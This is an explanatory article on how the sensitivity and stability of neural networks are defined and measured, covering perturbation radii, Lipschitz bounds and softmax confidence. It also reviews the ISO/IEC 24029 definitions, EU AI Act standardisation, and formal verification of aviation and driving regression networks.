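# Sensitivity of neural networks: how much outputs and confidence change when inputs vary

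## What sensitivity is and how it is expressed in numbers

The sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output, or its confidence in that output, changes when its input changes. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" with 90% confidence. After a slight blur, it may still return "cat" but with 60% confidence, or it may switch to "dog". Sensitivity measures the size of the change in both cases. Stability, which ISO standards define in different words, is a narrower property that concerns only whether the output stays the same.

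Engineers measure both because a network in use receives inputs that differ slightly from those in its test set. Cameras add noise, sensors drift, and people sometimes alter inputs to cause errors. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace much of the modern interest to the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier err. Szegedy and colleagues, who named them, offered an early explanation. They treated the network as a chain of operations, calculated a limit on how much each could amplify a change, and found that these limits were very large.

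The word "sensitivity" has an unrelated meaning in statistics, where the sensitivity of a test is the share of true cases it detects. Both meanings appear in writing about neural networks. For example, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an ISO table of classifier metrics in which "sensitivity" is a synonym for recall.

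### From inputs to scores and confidence

A network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result on. For an image, the input numbers are pixel brightnesses. A regression network returns a quantity, such as a distance in metres. A classifier returns one score per class, called a logit, and its label is the class with the highest score.

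A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With C classes and scores s₁ to s_C, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_C))

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses, as defined in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026). The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

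For example, a classifier might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each ranging from −5 to 5, and two classes with scores 2x₁ and x₂. The score gap is z = 2x₁ − x₂, and softmax gives the first class a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the input (1, 0) the scores are 2 and 0, so z = 2, the margin is also 2, and the confidence is 0.881. Real networks are far larger and not linear, but they also have inputs, class scores and confidences, and this example is small enough to check by hand.

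### Perturbations and neighbourhoods

A perturbation is a change to an input, and a distance measures its size. Two common distances are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance. The two can differ greatly when the input has many coordinates. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 coordinates, and adding 0.01 to each gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of about 0.55.

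The neighbourhood of an input is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance ε of it, called the radius. In the two-input example, the neighbourhood of (1, 0) with L∞ radius 0.25 is a square in which x₁ runs from 0.75 to 1.25 and x₂ from −0.25 to 0.25. Each input has a range 10 units wide, so the radius is 2.5% of that range. Distances of this kind are a poor measure of some perturbations. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by a large amount, even though a person sees the same picture. Wang and colleagues describe work that measures such changes by the angle of rotation or the shift in brightness instead.

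The domain is the set of inputs the network is meant to handle. A local measurement covers the neighbourhood of one input, whereas a global one covers every pair of inputs in the domain that lie within ε of each other. The distinction matters most for labels. Athavale and colleagues point out that no useful classifier can give both inputs the same label in every such pair, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary (the line x₂ = 2x₁ in the example) can be arbitrarily close. They therefore require matching labels only where confidence is high.

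A global limit on the score change does not have this problem. In the example, the score gaps of any two inputs within L∞ distance ε differ by at most 3ε, whichever side of the boundary each input is on. However, Wang and colleagues found several competing definitions of "global". Some researchers use the word for an average of local results over a test set, which leaves out inputs outside that set.

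### Four choices behind every figure

A sensitivity figure means very little unless the reader knows the four choices behind it: the domain, the permitted perturbations, the measure of output change, and the method of summarising many changes in one number.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to images and recorded how often four convolutional networks switched labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, brightening by 10% moved the images an average L2 distance of 19.1 and flipped 2.8% of the labels, while JPEG compression moved them 9.3 and flipped 21.7%. L2 distance alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect when the kinds of change differ. The domain also had a large effect. The same weak noise flipped 1.8% of labels on STL-10, another set of photographs, and 21.9% on retinal scans.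 Each network used the same main layers on all these datasets, and only its final layer was trained separately for each.

The measure of output change can be the change in a score, the change in a probability, or simply whether the label changed. For confidence, the natural quantity is the confidence shift. If c(x) is the confidence at input x and x′ is a perturbed version, then

confidence shift = c(x′) − c(x)

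Kalita and Singh average the absolute size of this shift over their six perturbations. They also note that the shift can be zero even when the label flips, because the formula compares the confidence in whichever class is predicted for each input. In the example, a perturbation of L∞ size 1.333 can move (1, 0) to a point where z = −2. The classifier then chooses the second class, again with confidence 0.881, so the confidence shift is zero even though the probability of the first class has fallen from 0.881 to 0.119. Anyone who reports confidence shifts should therefore also report label changes.

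That leaves the summary. Write f for the network's output and double bars for a distance. The three usual options are:

- Largest change: the maximum of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- Average change: the mean of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ when x′ is a random point of the neighbourhood
- Share above a threshold β: the probability that ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ > β for such a random point

Different measures of sensitivity can give different, equally correct numbers for the same classifier at the same input. Within L∞ radius 0.25 of (1, 0), z runs from 1.25 to 2.75, so the score gap changes by at most 0.75. The average change under uniform sampling is 0.271, little more than a third of the maximum, because the maximum occurs only at two corners of the square. The change exceeds 0.5 in an eighth of the neighbourhood.

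The right summary depends on its use. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier authors defined sensitivity as an expected deviation, which works well for tasks such as selecting weights or designing an architecture. But an average cannot support a safety proof, because it can be small even when a rare change is very large. The 2017 paper therefore defines "maximum sensitivity" as the largest change in the list above. Averages are still used where safety proofs are not the aim. For instance, *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) uses the expected squared output change under random input noise.

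The largest change in a neighbourhood does not show how common such changes are. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares a data point that keeps its correct label in 99% of its neighbourhood with one that keeps it in only 1%. Both fail a worst-case test, although random noise would rarely change the first label and would nearly always change the second. The paper instead measures the share of the neighbourhood that keeps the label. In the two-input example, the square of L∞ radius 1 around (1, 0) fails the worst-case test, but the label stays the same in 15/16 of it. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) applies a similar idea to pairs of inputs. It requires that, with high probability, the output change between a random nearby pair stays within a fixed multiple of the input change.

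The gap between sampling and the worst case can be very large. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, set a limit on how far the output of small image classifiers could move. Random sampling gave a compliance score of 100%. For slightly smaller networks with ordinary training, a verifier, a program that checks the entire neighbourhood, could confirm the same limit for only 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the traffic signs.

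### Slopes and Lipschitz constants

As the radius shrinks towards zero, the change per unit of input approaches a slope. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes, with one row per output and one column per input. For the score gap z in the example, the Jacobian is (2, −1) everywhere. Because z is linear, its largest change within an L∞ neighbourhood is exactly the radius times the sum of the absolute slopes, 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

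For a curved function, the same calculation is only an approximation. The slopes of the confidence at (1, 0) are about 0.210 and −0.105, which gives a predicted largest change of 0.079 in either direction. Confidence can actually fall by 0.104, to 0.777, or rise by 0.059, to 0.940, because slopes describe a function only close to a point, and at radius 0.25 the curvature already matters.

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to a whole region. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs there:

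L = maximum of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The Lipschitz constant of the score gap is 3 when input changes are measured in L∞ and √5, about 2.24, when they are measured in L2. Both values are equally correct, so a Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret unless the distance is stated. Some authors call any L that satisfies the inequality "a Lipschitz constant", but *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) reserves the name for the smallest such number and calls anything larger an upper bound. The stricter usage is better because a loose bound is little guide to how sensitive the network is.

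### Fixing the radius or fixing the change

One can fix a radius around the input and measure how much the output changes, or fix an acceptable output change and look for the largest radius that stays within it. Brau and colleagues distinguish between verification, which means trying to prove that the label stays the same throughout a given radius, and certification, which means computing a radius within which a given input's label stays the same. A complete verifier can also be used for certification through binary search, by testing a radius and then trying a larger one if the label holds or a smaller one if it doesn't.

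In the example, a radius of 0.25 allows a score change of 0.75. If confidence may fall by at most 0.1 from its value at (1, 0), the radius can be up to 0.243. If only the label matters, the radius can be up to 0.667, because the label can flip once 3ε exceeds 2.

That last number, the smallest radius at which the label can change, is a common way to express stability, and one can compute it for every input in a test set. Wang and colleagues describe two statistics that summarise the results. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose smallest label-changing radius is at or below a chosen threshold, and adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs. For the inputs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, 0), the radii are 0.167, 0.667 and 2. With a threshold of 1, the frequency is two in three and the severity is 0.417. Despite the name, a lower severity is worse, because smaller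 changes can flip the label.

The exact radius is usually too hard to compute for a real network. An attack that finds a label change gives an upper bound on the radius, and a proof that the label stays the same within some distance gives a lower bound. Choosing a sensible radius depends on the data, and there is no formula for it.

### What the margin guarantees

The label changes only if another class's score reaches that of the top class, so the fall in the top score plus the rise in the other must be at least the margin. Kalita and Singh prove this for any classifier and any perturbation. The label is therefore stable if the score gap changes by less than the margin. At (1, 0), the margin is 2 and the gap changes by at most 0.75 within radius 0.25, so every point in the square has the same label.

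A Lipschitz constant converts the margin into a radius within which the label is guaranteed not to change. If no score can change by more than L times the L∞ distance between inputs, then moving the input by ε changes the gap between two scores by at most 2Lε. The label therefore stays the same for every input change smaller than the margin divided by 2L. If input and output distances are both L2, the factor 2 becomes √2, because the bound then covers the combined change in all scores, and two scores cannot both change by the full amount. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives the L2 version and applies it to the scores before softmax.

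The guarantee is conservative. In the example the steeper score is 2x₁, so L = 2 and the guaranteed L∞ radius is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, while the true limit is 0.667. The guaranteed radius is smaller because the formula uses L = 2 for both scores, although x₂ is only half as steep as 2x₁. In deep networks the gap can be much larger. Brau and colleagues note that bounding L by multiplying together the constants of the separate layers takes little computation but typically gives a large overestimate, and hence a very small guaranteed radius.

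A network's output can be sensitive to its input even when the label stays the same. Throughout the square around (1, 0), the label is constant but confidence ranges from 0.777 to 0.940. Casadio and colleagues describe a handwritten digit that a network barely recognises as a 7. A small perturbation could raise the probability of a 7 from 51% to 91% without changing the label, while a drop from 51% to 49% would change the label to a 9 even though the output barely moved. They conclude that testing the label and testing the output change give the same result for confident predictions but different results for uncertain ones, and they prefer to limit the output change. That seems right when the confidence itself is used, for instance to decide which cases a person should review. When a system acts on the label alone, a change of label matters even if the change in output is small.

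Stability does not imply correctness, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about an input and every input near it. In Kalita and Singh's tests on retinal scans, ResNet-18 kept its label in 91% of trials but classified only 63% of the scans correctly. The 91% slightly overstates its stability, because one of the six perturbations, a two-degree rotation, left these small images unchanged.

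### Why confident predictions hardly move

With softmax, the effect of a score change on confidence depends on the current confidence. For two classes, the slope of the confidence c with respect to the score gap is c(1 − c), which peaks at 1/4 when c = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as c approaches 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, confirm that 1/4 is the exact Lipschitz constant of the two-class formula, correcting an earlier published value of 1. For any number of classes, Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the probabilities change by at most half as much as the scores when both changes are measured in the same Lp norm, such as L2 or L∞. The two constants are compatible because, if one of two scores rises by h and the other falls by h, the gap changes by 2h and the confidence by at most a quarter of that, or h/2.

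The input (3, 0), where z = 6, shows the flattening. The same L∞ radius of 0.25 changes the score by as much as before.

| Within L∞ radius 0.25 | At (1, 0) | At (3, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score gap z | 2 | 6 |
| Confidence | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Largest change in z | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Slope of confidence with respect to z | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| Largest fall in confidence | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Largest rise in confidence | 0.059 | 0.001 |
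| Radius at which the label can flip | 0.667 | 2 |

The classifier's scores are equally sensitive at both inputs, but its confidence is nearly forty times less sensitive at (3, 0). When a classifier is already confident, a small change in its confidence may therefore be due more to the shape of softmax than to stability in the layers before it.

The scale of the scores also matters. Doubling both scores in the example, to 4x₁ and 2x₂, leaves every input's label and label-changing radius unchanged. At (1, 0), however, the largest score change doubles to 1.5, and the largest fall in confidence shrinks from 0.104 to 0.058. Comparing raw score changes from two networks therefore requires knowing their margins too.

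A relative measure avoids this problem. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, divide the proportional change in the output by the proportional change in the input. For the score gap at (1, 0), with L∞ distances, this ratio is 37.5% over 25%, or 1.5, both before and after the doubling. They measured the ratio for the scores of two image classifiers, using perturbations that an attack algorithm had designed to change the label. It averaged about 100 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19. At a ratio of 100, altering an image by 0.1% of its overall magnitude changes the scores by 10%. However, the ratio grows without limit as the output approaches zero, which for a score gap happens at the decision boundary.

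## The ISO definitions of sensitivity and stability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The series defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Engineers can check two properties, sensitivity and stability, as evidence of robustness.

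The main source for the terms "sensitivity" and "stability" is Part 2 (2023) of ISO/IEC's series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It covers formal methods, which aim to prove statements about everything a network can output for a given set of inputs. Part 1 (2021) is an overview that imposes no requirements, and Part 3 (2025), on statistical methods, is still a draft. The parts define the two terms differently.

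| Document | Stability | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part 1 (2021) | How far the outcome changes when the input varies | The share of true cases that a classifier detects |
| Part 2 (2023) | How far the output remains the same | How far the output varies |
| Draft Part 3 (2025) | The ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations | The ability to produce outputs within a neighbourhood, or the variation of confidence |

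In Part 1, "stability" therefore had almost the same meaning as "sensitivity" has in Part 2, so a reference to "the ISO definition" of either word is ambiguous without the part number.

### What a domain must specify

Every criterion in Part 2 applies to a domain. Under clause 5.2, a domain is described by attributes, which are measurable or observable properties of the inputs. For a system that captures faces, ISO/IEC suggests attributes such as a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face visible. For text, an attribute could be the maximum sentence length.

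ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Clause 5.2 requires only that clearly defined attributes determine the domain. It recommends that the description be sufficient for the system to do its task, that the training data resemble the data expected in use, and that the attributes have limits.

The limits matter for sensitivity because a developer also uses attributes to create new inputs from existing ones. If brightness is an attribute, the developer can brighten a photograph up to the stated limit, and anything brighter is outside the domain. The domain thus caps the size of a perturbation but does not specify which radius below that cap to test.

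ISO/IEC calls a domain "bounded" if it contains a finite number of objects, which can mislead readers with a mathematical background. A mathematician would call the range from −5 to 5 bounded, but two real-number inputs in that range do not form a bounded domain under the ISO/IEC definition, because the range contains infinitely many numbers. The difference rarely matters on a computer, which stores only finitely many numbers. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels do form a bounded domain, but the number of possible images has 7,399 digits. Such a domain is far too large to check input by input, which is one reason for using proofs.

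### Stability for decisions, sensitivity for quantities

Part 2 defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". Under clause 5.3, a developer can ask whether the variation stays under a threshold or what the largest domain is in which the network is stable. For example, the label of the two-input classifier introduced earlier, with score gap z = 2x₁ − x₂, is stable around the input (1, 0) up to an L∞ radius of 0.667.

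A stability criterion must define the input values, the output values and the expected stability property. It must also hold throughout the domain, so passing on every image in a test set is not enough. A stable classifier must make the same decision for every input in the domain. The developer therefore needs to know in advance that the right answer is the same throughout. If the domain contained both cats and dogs, a perfectly stable classifier would be wrong about some of them.

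ISO/IEC recommends a stability criterion for any network decision, such as classification or identification. It advises against using stability properties for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in input can correctly produce a large change in output. These properties can still help compare networks on such systems.

Clause 5.4 defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. A sensitivity criterion must name at least its domain and the thresholds to check. ISO/IEC considers such criteria especially suited to regression and interpolation, partly because they often allow a direct proof against the true values. A more basic reason is that a network that estimates distance will almost never return exactly the same number for two slightly different images. Requiring identical outputs would fail every useful network, but limiting the change to half a metre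 might be reasonable. Such a limit makes less sense for a class label, which either changes or stays the same.

The two terms overlap, because a requirement that variation stay under a threshold can be a stability property and is also the usual form of a sensitivity criterion. The choice between them does not have to depend on the type of network. A classifier also produces scores and probabilities, and a developer can set a limit on how much those vary.

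Clause 5.4 contains no formula. A natural reading, at a single input x with radius ε and output variation bound β, is

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ β for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

But "variation" could also mean the whole range of outputs. Within L∞ radius 0.25 of (1, 0), the score gap z ranges from 1.25 to 2.75, so it moves at most 0.75 from its central value of 2, but its total range is 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the classifier passes if variation means distance from the central value and fails if it means total range. A sensitivity criterion should therefore include the formula for variation.

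### Rotating an image within 5 degrees

In Clause 5.1's example of a local property, a network that correctly classifies an image as a car must also classify it as a car after any rotation within 5 degrees. The property specifies the starting input, the perturbation, its limit and the required output. It is a stability property because it concerns the label. A sensitivity version could require that confidence in "car" fall by at most 0.1 over the same rotations.

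The property covers every angle up to the limit. A tester who rotates the image in one-degree steps from −5 to 5 degrees checks only 11 images and could miss a failure at 2.5 degrees. Even a proof for every angle would apply only to this image, not to other photographs of cars.

A global property holds for all possible inputs. ISO/IEC describes global properties as harder to specify, except where each input has its own meaning. For example, a developer can state valid values for each input to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but the brightness of a single pixel has no comparable meaning.

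The 5-degree figure is only an example, and a developer can choose another. A car-mounted camera stays roughly level, so 5 degrees may be more than necessary. A satellite photograph has no natural upright orientation, so the domain may include every angle.

### When two networks are comparable

Part 2 allows networks to be compared by stability or by sensitivity only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and is used to prove the same objective. These conditions rule out some mistakes, such as comparing one network's results under 5 degrees of rotation with another's under 10.

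They are not enough to compare raw scores fairly. Doubling the scores in the two-input example changes no decision, but it raises the largest score change near (1, 0) from 0.75 to 1.5. If a criterion limits that change to 1, the original passes and the doubled version fails, although the task, domain and objective are identical.

### A note that contradicts its definition

Each of the two definitions in Part 2 has a note. According to the note on stability, a more stable network is less likely to change its output when input changes are noise, which agrees with the definition. According to the note on sensitivity, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This contradicts the definition, under which a more sensitive network's output varies more. A network that returns the same output for every input has no sensitivity by the definition,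 but by the note it would be as sensitive as a network can be.

The note had the opposite meaning a year earlier. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the draft of Part 2 that national bodies voted on, described sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative" and stability as not responding when the change is noise. The editors later turned both notes into comparisons between networks and probably copied "less likely" from the stability note into the sensitivity note by mistake.

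Another sentence got worse between the draft and publication. The 2022 draft described changes in lighting or weather as not expected to change the network's output. In the published version, they are not expected to change its "robustness", which makes little sense to verify.

Readers can ignore the faulty note, since clause 5.4 repeats the definition almost word for word. However, the 2022 notes made a useful distinction that the definitions lack, between input changes that should affect the output and those that should not. A good digit classifier keeps its label when a handwritten 6 is tilted by 5 degrees, but changes it when the 6 is turned upside down, because the image now shows a 9. A sensitivity figure alone does not show whether the input change should matter, so it cannot establish whether a large output change is a fault.

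### Sensitivity as an ability in the draft of Part 3

The draft of Part 3, dated 8 December 2025, formally defines stability but not sensitivity. It describes sensitivity later, among the ways a system might respond to perturbations. Sensitivity is described both as the system's ability to keep its outputs "within a certain neighborhood" as the inputs vary and as the amount by which its confidence varies. The inputs can vary within a neighbourhood "of a certain size considering the domain".

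Two of these changes are improvements. Confidence now counts explicitly, so a fall from 90% to 60% is sensitivity even if the label stays "cat". Under Part 2, that depended on whether the developer treated the label or the probabilities as the output. The draft also ties the size of the input neighbourhood to the domain, which helps because a radius of 0.25 is 2.5% of an input range from −5 to 5 but 25% of a range from 0 to 1. However, the draft contains no rule for deriving the size from the domain. A developer could use a percentage of the range, the usual error of a sensor or the largest change that a person would not notice, and these can give very different radii.

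The new wording is also ambiguous because "neighborhood" covers both how far the input may move and how far the output may move. These quantities often have different units, such as degrees of rotation and metres of estimated distance. In the two-input example, a "neighborhood of 0.25" around (1, 0) could be an input radius, in which case the score gap changes by up to 0.75. It could also be an output tolerance, in which case the input may move by only 0.083 before the gap can change by more than 0.25. Using separate symbols, such as ε for the input radius and β for the output bound, removes this ambiguity.

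The phrase "high sensitivity" is also ambiguous, so a reader who sees only "the network has high sensitivity" cannot tell whether that is good or bad. It is good if sensitivity means the ability to keep outputs close together, but usually bad if it means the variation of confidence, because the network's confidence then changes a lot. Both meanings occur in the same sentence of the draft. Elsewhere in the draft, a large drop in performance under added noise is a sign that "the model is sensitive to small input changes", which is the everyday, unfavourable meaning.

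One of the draft's own examples is more complicated because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. In this example, from a method of testing language models called CheckList, the tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that confidence in positive sentiment rises, or at least does not fall by more than a threshold, so a large rise would be welcome.

An earlier passage of the draft is clearer. It distinguishes a system whose output should stay the same under perturbation from one whose output should change, but only within a given limit. Part 3 could base both definitions on that distinction and keep Part 2's meaning of sensitivity as an amount of change.

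### Thresholds without prescribed values

The draft's rules for thresholds mostly cover when to set them and what to document. At the start of a project, the developer must specify the objectives for robustness and how to measure them. The developer should also describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations, and justify that description. The developer must then set thresholds and document the reasons for them. If the developer sets no threshold at this stage, the draft requires one during design, based on a baseline measurement of performance.

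The meaning of a threshold depends on the method:

- If the developer measures performance with and without a perturbation, the drop must be below the threshold.
- If the developer runs a specific test many times, the share of failed tests must be below it.
- If the developer estimates the probability that a property fails, that probability must be below a critical value.

For each of these, ISO/IEC requires the developer to choose the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, domain, use and its context, existing knowledge and good practice. Estimates based on Lipschitz constants have no threshold because they serve only to compare networks. The draft also links robustness with low entropy, meaning that the predicted probabilities are concentrated on few classes.

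A sensitivity test of this kind needs at least three numbers: the input radius, the permitted output change and the permitted share of failures. In the two-input example, the score gap changes by more than 0.5 at 12.5% of the points within L∞ radius 0.25 of (1, 0). If the permitted change is 0.5, the classifier passes when up to 15% of random tests may fail, but not when the limit is 10%. It would not meet a formal criterion under Part 2 with the same radius and permitted change, because a proof must cover every point within the radius.

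The draft prescribes none of these numbers. Even for adversarial attacks, it refers to a fixed maximum perturbation without giving a value. A developer can therefore pass almost any sensitivity threshold by choosing a tiny radius, because the output of a typical network changes very little when the input moves by a small enough amount. The documented justification is the safeguard against this, and its effectiveness depends on whether someone competent reviews it.

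The draft may still change. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the ballot would run until 27 April 2026. ISO/IEC's project page lists "close of voting" as the draft's latest stage.

### Vagueness and the EU AI Act

These choices matter legally in Europe because Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness but sets no metrics or thresholds. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

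Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that neither the Act nor the existing standards give providers enough direction. They call Part 1 of the ISO series highly generic, and note that it was the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted. They also object that the series treats all neural networks alike, whatever their design or use. They think broad standards leave so much room for interpretation that compliance could become superficial. They considered Part 3 promising but doubted that one document could be specific enough. They wrote before the December 2025 draft, which adds a procedure for setting thresholds. However, that draft gives no values and no guidance for particular uses, which supports much of their doubt.

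Tamponi and colleagues oppose using one set of numerical limits for every application. They compare two studies that used similar networks to detect disease in medical images. One tested a classifier of kidney-cancer slides with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured the loss of accuracy in the same way, but a perturbation limit for the first study would not have helped in the second, where the risk came from a different patient population. The group therefore proposes common principles and terms, more detailed standards for each field below them, and a shared, regularly updated collection of tests and good practices.

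Research on auditing also supports leaving the values to each use. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners. They conclude that audits cannot rely on a single fixed procedure, because the claims, the systems and the auditor's access differ. But they also note that results are hard to compare when evaluations use different perturbations, severities, metrics and pass marks.

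Setting values separately for each use seems right, since no single radius could suit car cameras, X-rays and speech, but the standard should still specify what developers report. Part 2 requires a sensitivity criterion to name its domain and thresholds, but not the distance used for input changes, the measure of output change or the way of summarising many changes. Requiring developers to state all of these, and to give the radius as a share of the input range as well, would still leave them free to choose the values. Readers could then see at once if a network had passed only because the radius was tiny.

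The European standard meant to cover robustness has been delayed and reorganised. The standards supporting the Act were originally due in April 2025. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). At the time, the robustness draft was prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". In February 2026, ETUC reported that the draft was about to go to the Commission, ahead of a public enquiry.

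By July, prEN 18229-2 covered a different subject. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as "Transparency" in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). Robustness has moved to a new Part 5. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for that part and lists no draft text. Accuracy became DIN's Part 4 on the same day.

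The old title still causes confusion. DIN lists the 2026 draft of Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract below that title is about transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, cites prEN 18229-2 as a key reference under its former title. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the first standard approved in support of the Act, in June 2026, concerns quality management. Providers still have to choose and defend their own sensitivity thresholds.

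## Regression networks in aviation and driving

For regression networks, which return a quantity instead of a label, ISO/IEC recommends limiting how much the output may change. In one early example, Collins Aerospace built a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings and checked it around individual inputs. In another, researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Liverpool built a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and proved a single limit that holds for every input in its domain.

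### The bearing-life estimator

A component's remaining useful life is how long it can keep working before it needs repair or replacement. With a good estimate, an airline can service a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins used a remaining-useful-life estimator for bearings in airborne equipment as the test case in their joint report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page, its estimates are for maintenance on the ground.

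Collins also submitted the estimator to VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe three convolutional networks with 5,500 to 28,000 neurons. The typical input for such an estimator is a time window, meaning readings from several sensors at successive moments. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, put its size at 400 to 800 numbers. The benchmark has three types of property:

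- Robustness: between 2 and 16 of the inputs may move by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: inputs shift steadily in one direction, by 5% to 20%.
- If-then: whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the predicted life must lie in an expected range.

Only the robustness property corresponds to a sensitivity criterion. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within the neighbourhood whose output breaks the limit. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

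Collins engineers describe their method in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023). They wanted properties that hold for every input, but replaced each with a set of local properties around the points of the test set. They checked these with abstract interpretation, which calculates a range that must contain every output the network can produce for inputs in a given neighbourhood. If the range is within the limit, the local property holds. If it isn't, the range may be wider than the actual outputs, so they used simulation-based falsification to search for a real input that breaks the limit.

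EASA concluded that the demonstration gave concrete evidence that formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks. The local checks also don't cover all the inputs between test points. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the question of how closely these checks approximate the global property.

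### Turning a sensor tolerance into a radius

The competition reports do not state what the 5% to 40% are percentages of, or how much the predicted life may change. The first omission makes a large difference. If a temperature sensor covers 0 to 200 °C and reads 20 °C, 5% of the range is 10 °C, but 5% of the reading is 1 °C.

A perturbation radius is easier to defend if it comes from the sensor's data sheet. If this sensor is accurate to within 2 °C, the radius is 1% of its 200 °C range. A 40% perturbation would be 80 °C, which looks more like a broken sensor than ordinary noise. The benchmark's largest perturbations are probably meant to challenge the verifiers, and a developer should not copy them without a reason.

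Different sensors have different tolerances, so the neighbourhood is usually a box with sides of different lengths. Dividing every input by its own tolerance turns the box into an L∞ neighbourhood of radius 1. When the input is a time window of readings, a drifting sensor shifts all its readings together, whereas random noise changes each one separately. A verifier that lets every reading vary independently covers both cases, but it also covers combinations that no real sensor would produce, so it may reject an adequate network. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, address noise in such time series for networks that estimate battery charge and remaining life.

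The output limit need not be the same in both directions. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk on networks that stand in for slower engineering calculations, gives each input x a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). The inputs may move within a neighbourhood set at 5% of |x|. For a single output, the property holds if

max( f(x′) − u(x), l(x) − f(x′) ) ≤ 0 for every x′ in the neighbourhood

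The expression on the left is the amount by which the output overshoots the band. Setting the limits at f(x) − β and f(x) + β gives the usual sensitivity criterion. But overestimating a bearing's life is more dangerous than underestimating it, so a developer could reasonably set the upper limit closer to f(x). A radius proportional to the reading allows almost no variation near zero, which is a drawback if the sensor is just as noisy there.

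### What Collins means by stability

Collins uses "stability" for what Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series calls sensitivity. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 talk that outlines ForMuLA, Cofer of Collins defines stability by asking whether "small input disturbances result in large output deviations". This definition concerns the amount of change and matches the older meaning of "stability" in Part 1 of the series. In VNN-COMP, the same property is called "robustness".

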